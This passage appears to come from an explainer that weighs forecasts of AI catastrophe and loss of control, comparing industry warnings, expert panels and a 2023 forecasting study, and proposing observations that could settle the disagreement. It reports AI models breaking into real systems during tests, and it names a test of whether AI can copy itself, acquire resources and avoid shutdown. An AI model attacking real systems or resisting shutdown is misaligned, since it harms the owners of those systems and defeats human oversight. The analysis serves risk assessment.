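In September several people who build or study AI warned of danger on much shorter timescales. Veiga reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that without more work on safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together might gain control of the internet within six to twelve months. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

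President Trump replied by playing down the need for his administration to restrain AI, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, advised by more than a hundred experts, was more cautious. It found early signs of some of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could lead to a loss of control, and called the risk's likelihood and timing "unusually ambiguous". But the report came out before the summer's break-ins.

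Coxon puts the chance of extinction by about 2036 at 10%. The panel's experts put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, which would include extinction, at only 2%, so they and Coxon can't both be right. The experts answered before the break-ins became public, but the four AI models' forecasts from 10 September were also low, at 0.01% for a catastrophe within twelve months and less than 0.5% for one by 2030.

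Amodei's warning is compatible with those numbers, because agents could take over much of the internet without killing anyone. It is also conditional, like Kennedy's forecast about nuclear states. If nothing has happened by September 2027, Amodei could say companies improved their safeguards in time, and critics could say the danger was never real.

Insiders know things that outside forecasters don't, and it is hard to see how calling for slower work helps Amodei's company commercially. But the people who worry most about AI are also more likely to become safety researchers. The concern extends beyond a few individuals. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, although they may want this without believing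 that catastrophe is close.

### Observations that would separate the views

A few more years without a catastrophe would tell us very little about which view is right, because the forecasts already make that outcome likely. The experts forecast a 99.92% chance of reaching the end of 2030 without an AI catastrophe if progress is slow, and a 99% chance if it is rapid. Even Coxon's figure implies a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade.

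The best test the 2023 participants found was whether METR, a group that evaluates AI models, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. The sceptics' forecast of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1% if it happened, and the concerned group's would fall from 25% to about 23% if it did not. The summer's break-ins show part of the required ability, but AI would also have to survive on a server while people tried to remove it.

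Even this test would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. The participants did not expect news about cyberattacks to bring the typical pair closer together, and they expected AI solving new mathematical problems to push them slightly further apart. Much of the AI news that made headlines in 2026 was therefore evidence of a kind they had not expected to reduce the disagreement.

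Economic growth would be a clearer test of speed. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%, and every sceptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. But growth would not show which group is right about harm. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect.

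A deadly accident might not settle the question either. The institute asked participants what they would conclude if AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. One concerned participant said the chance of extinction would then be 90%. Another said 6%, presumably because they expected governments to react. An accident would be more informative if forecasters said beforehand how they would interpret it.

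The two views differ most clearly on the order in which harms will arrive, so that order may be the best evidence. If the slow view is right, AI will cause accidents that kill dozens before any that kill thousands, and each accident will make the next less likely. If the first disaster killed thousands, that would be strong evidence against the slow view.

The break-ins provide an earlier and much safer test. AI companies now know that their models may attack real systems during tests, and they have strong reasons to prevent it. If stronger models stop attacking real systems over the next year or two, that would support the slow view's claim that problems get corrected. If the break-ins continue and become more damaging, the models are probably improving faster than their makers can fix them.
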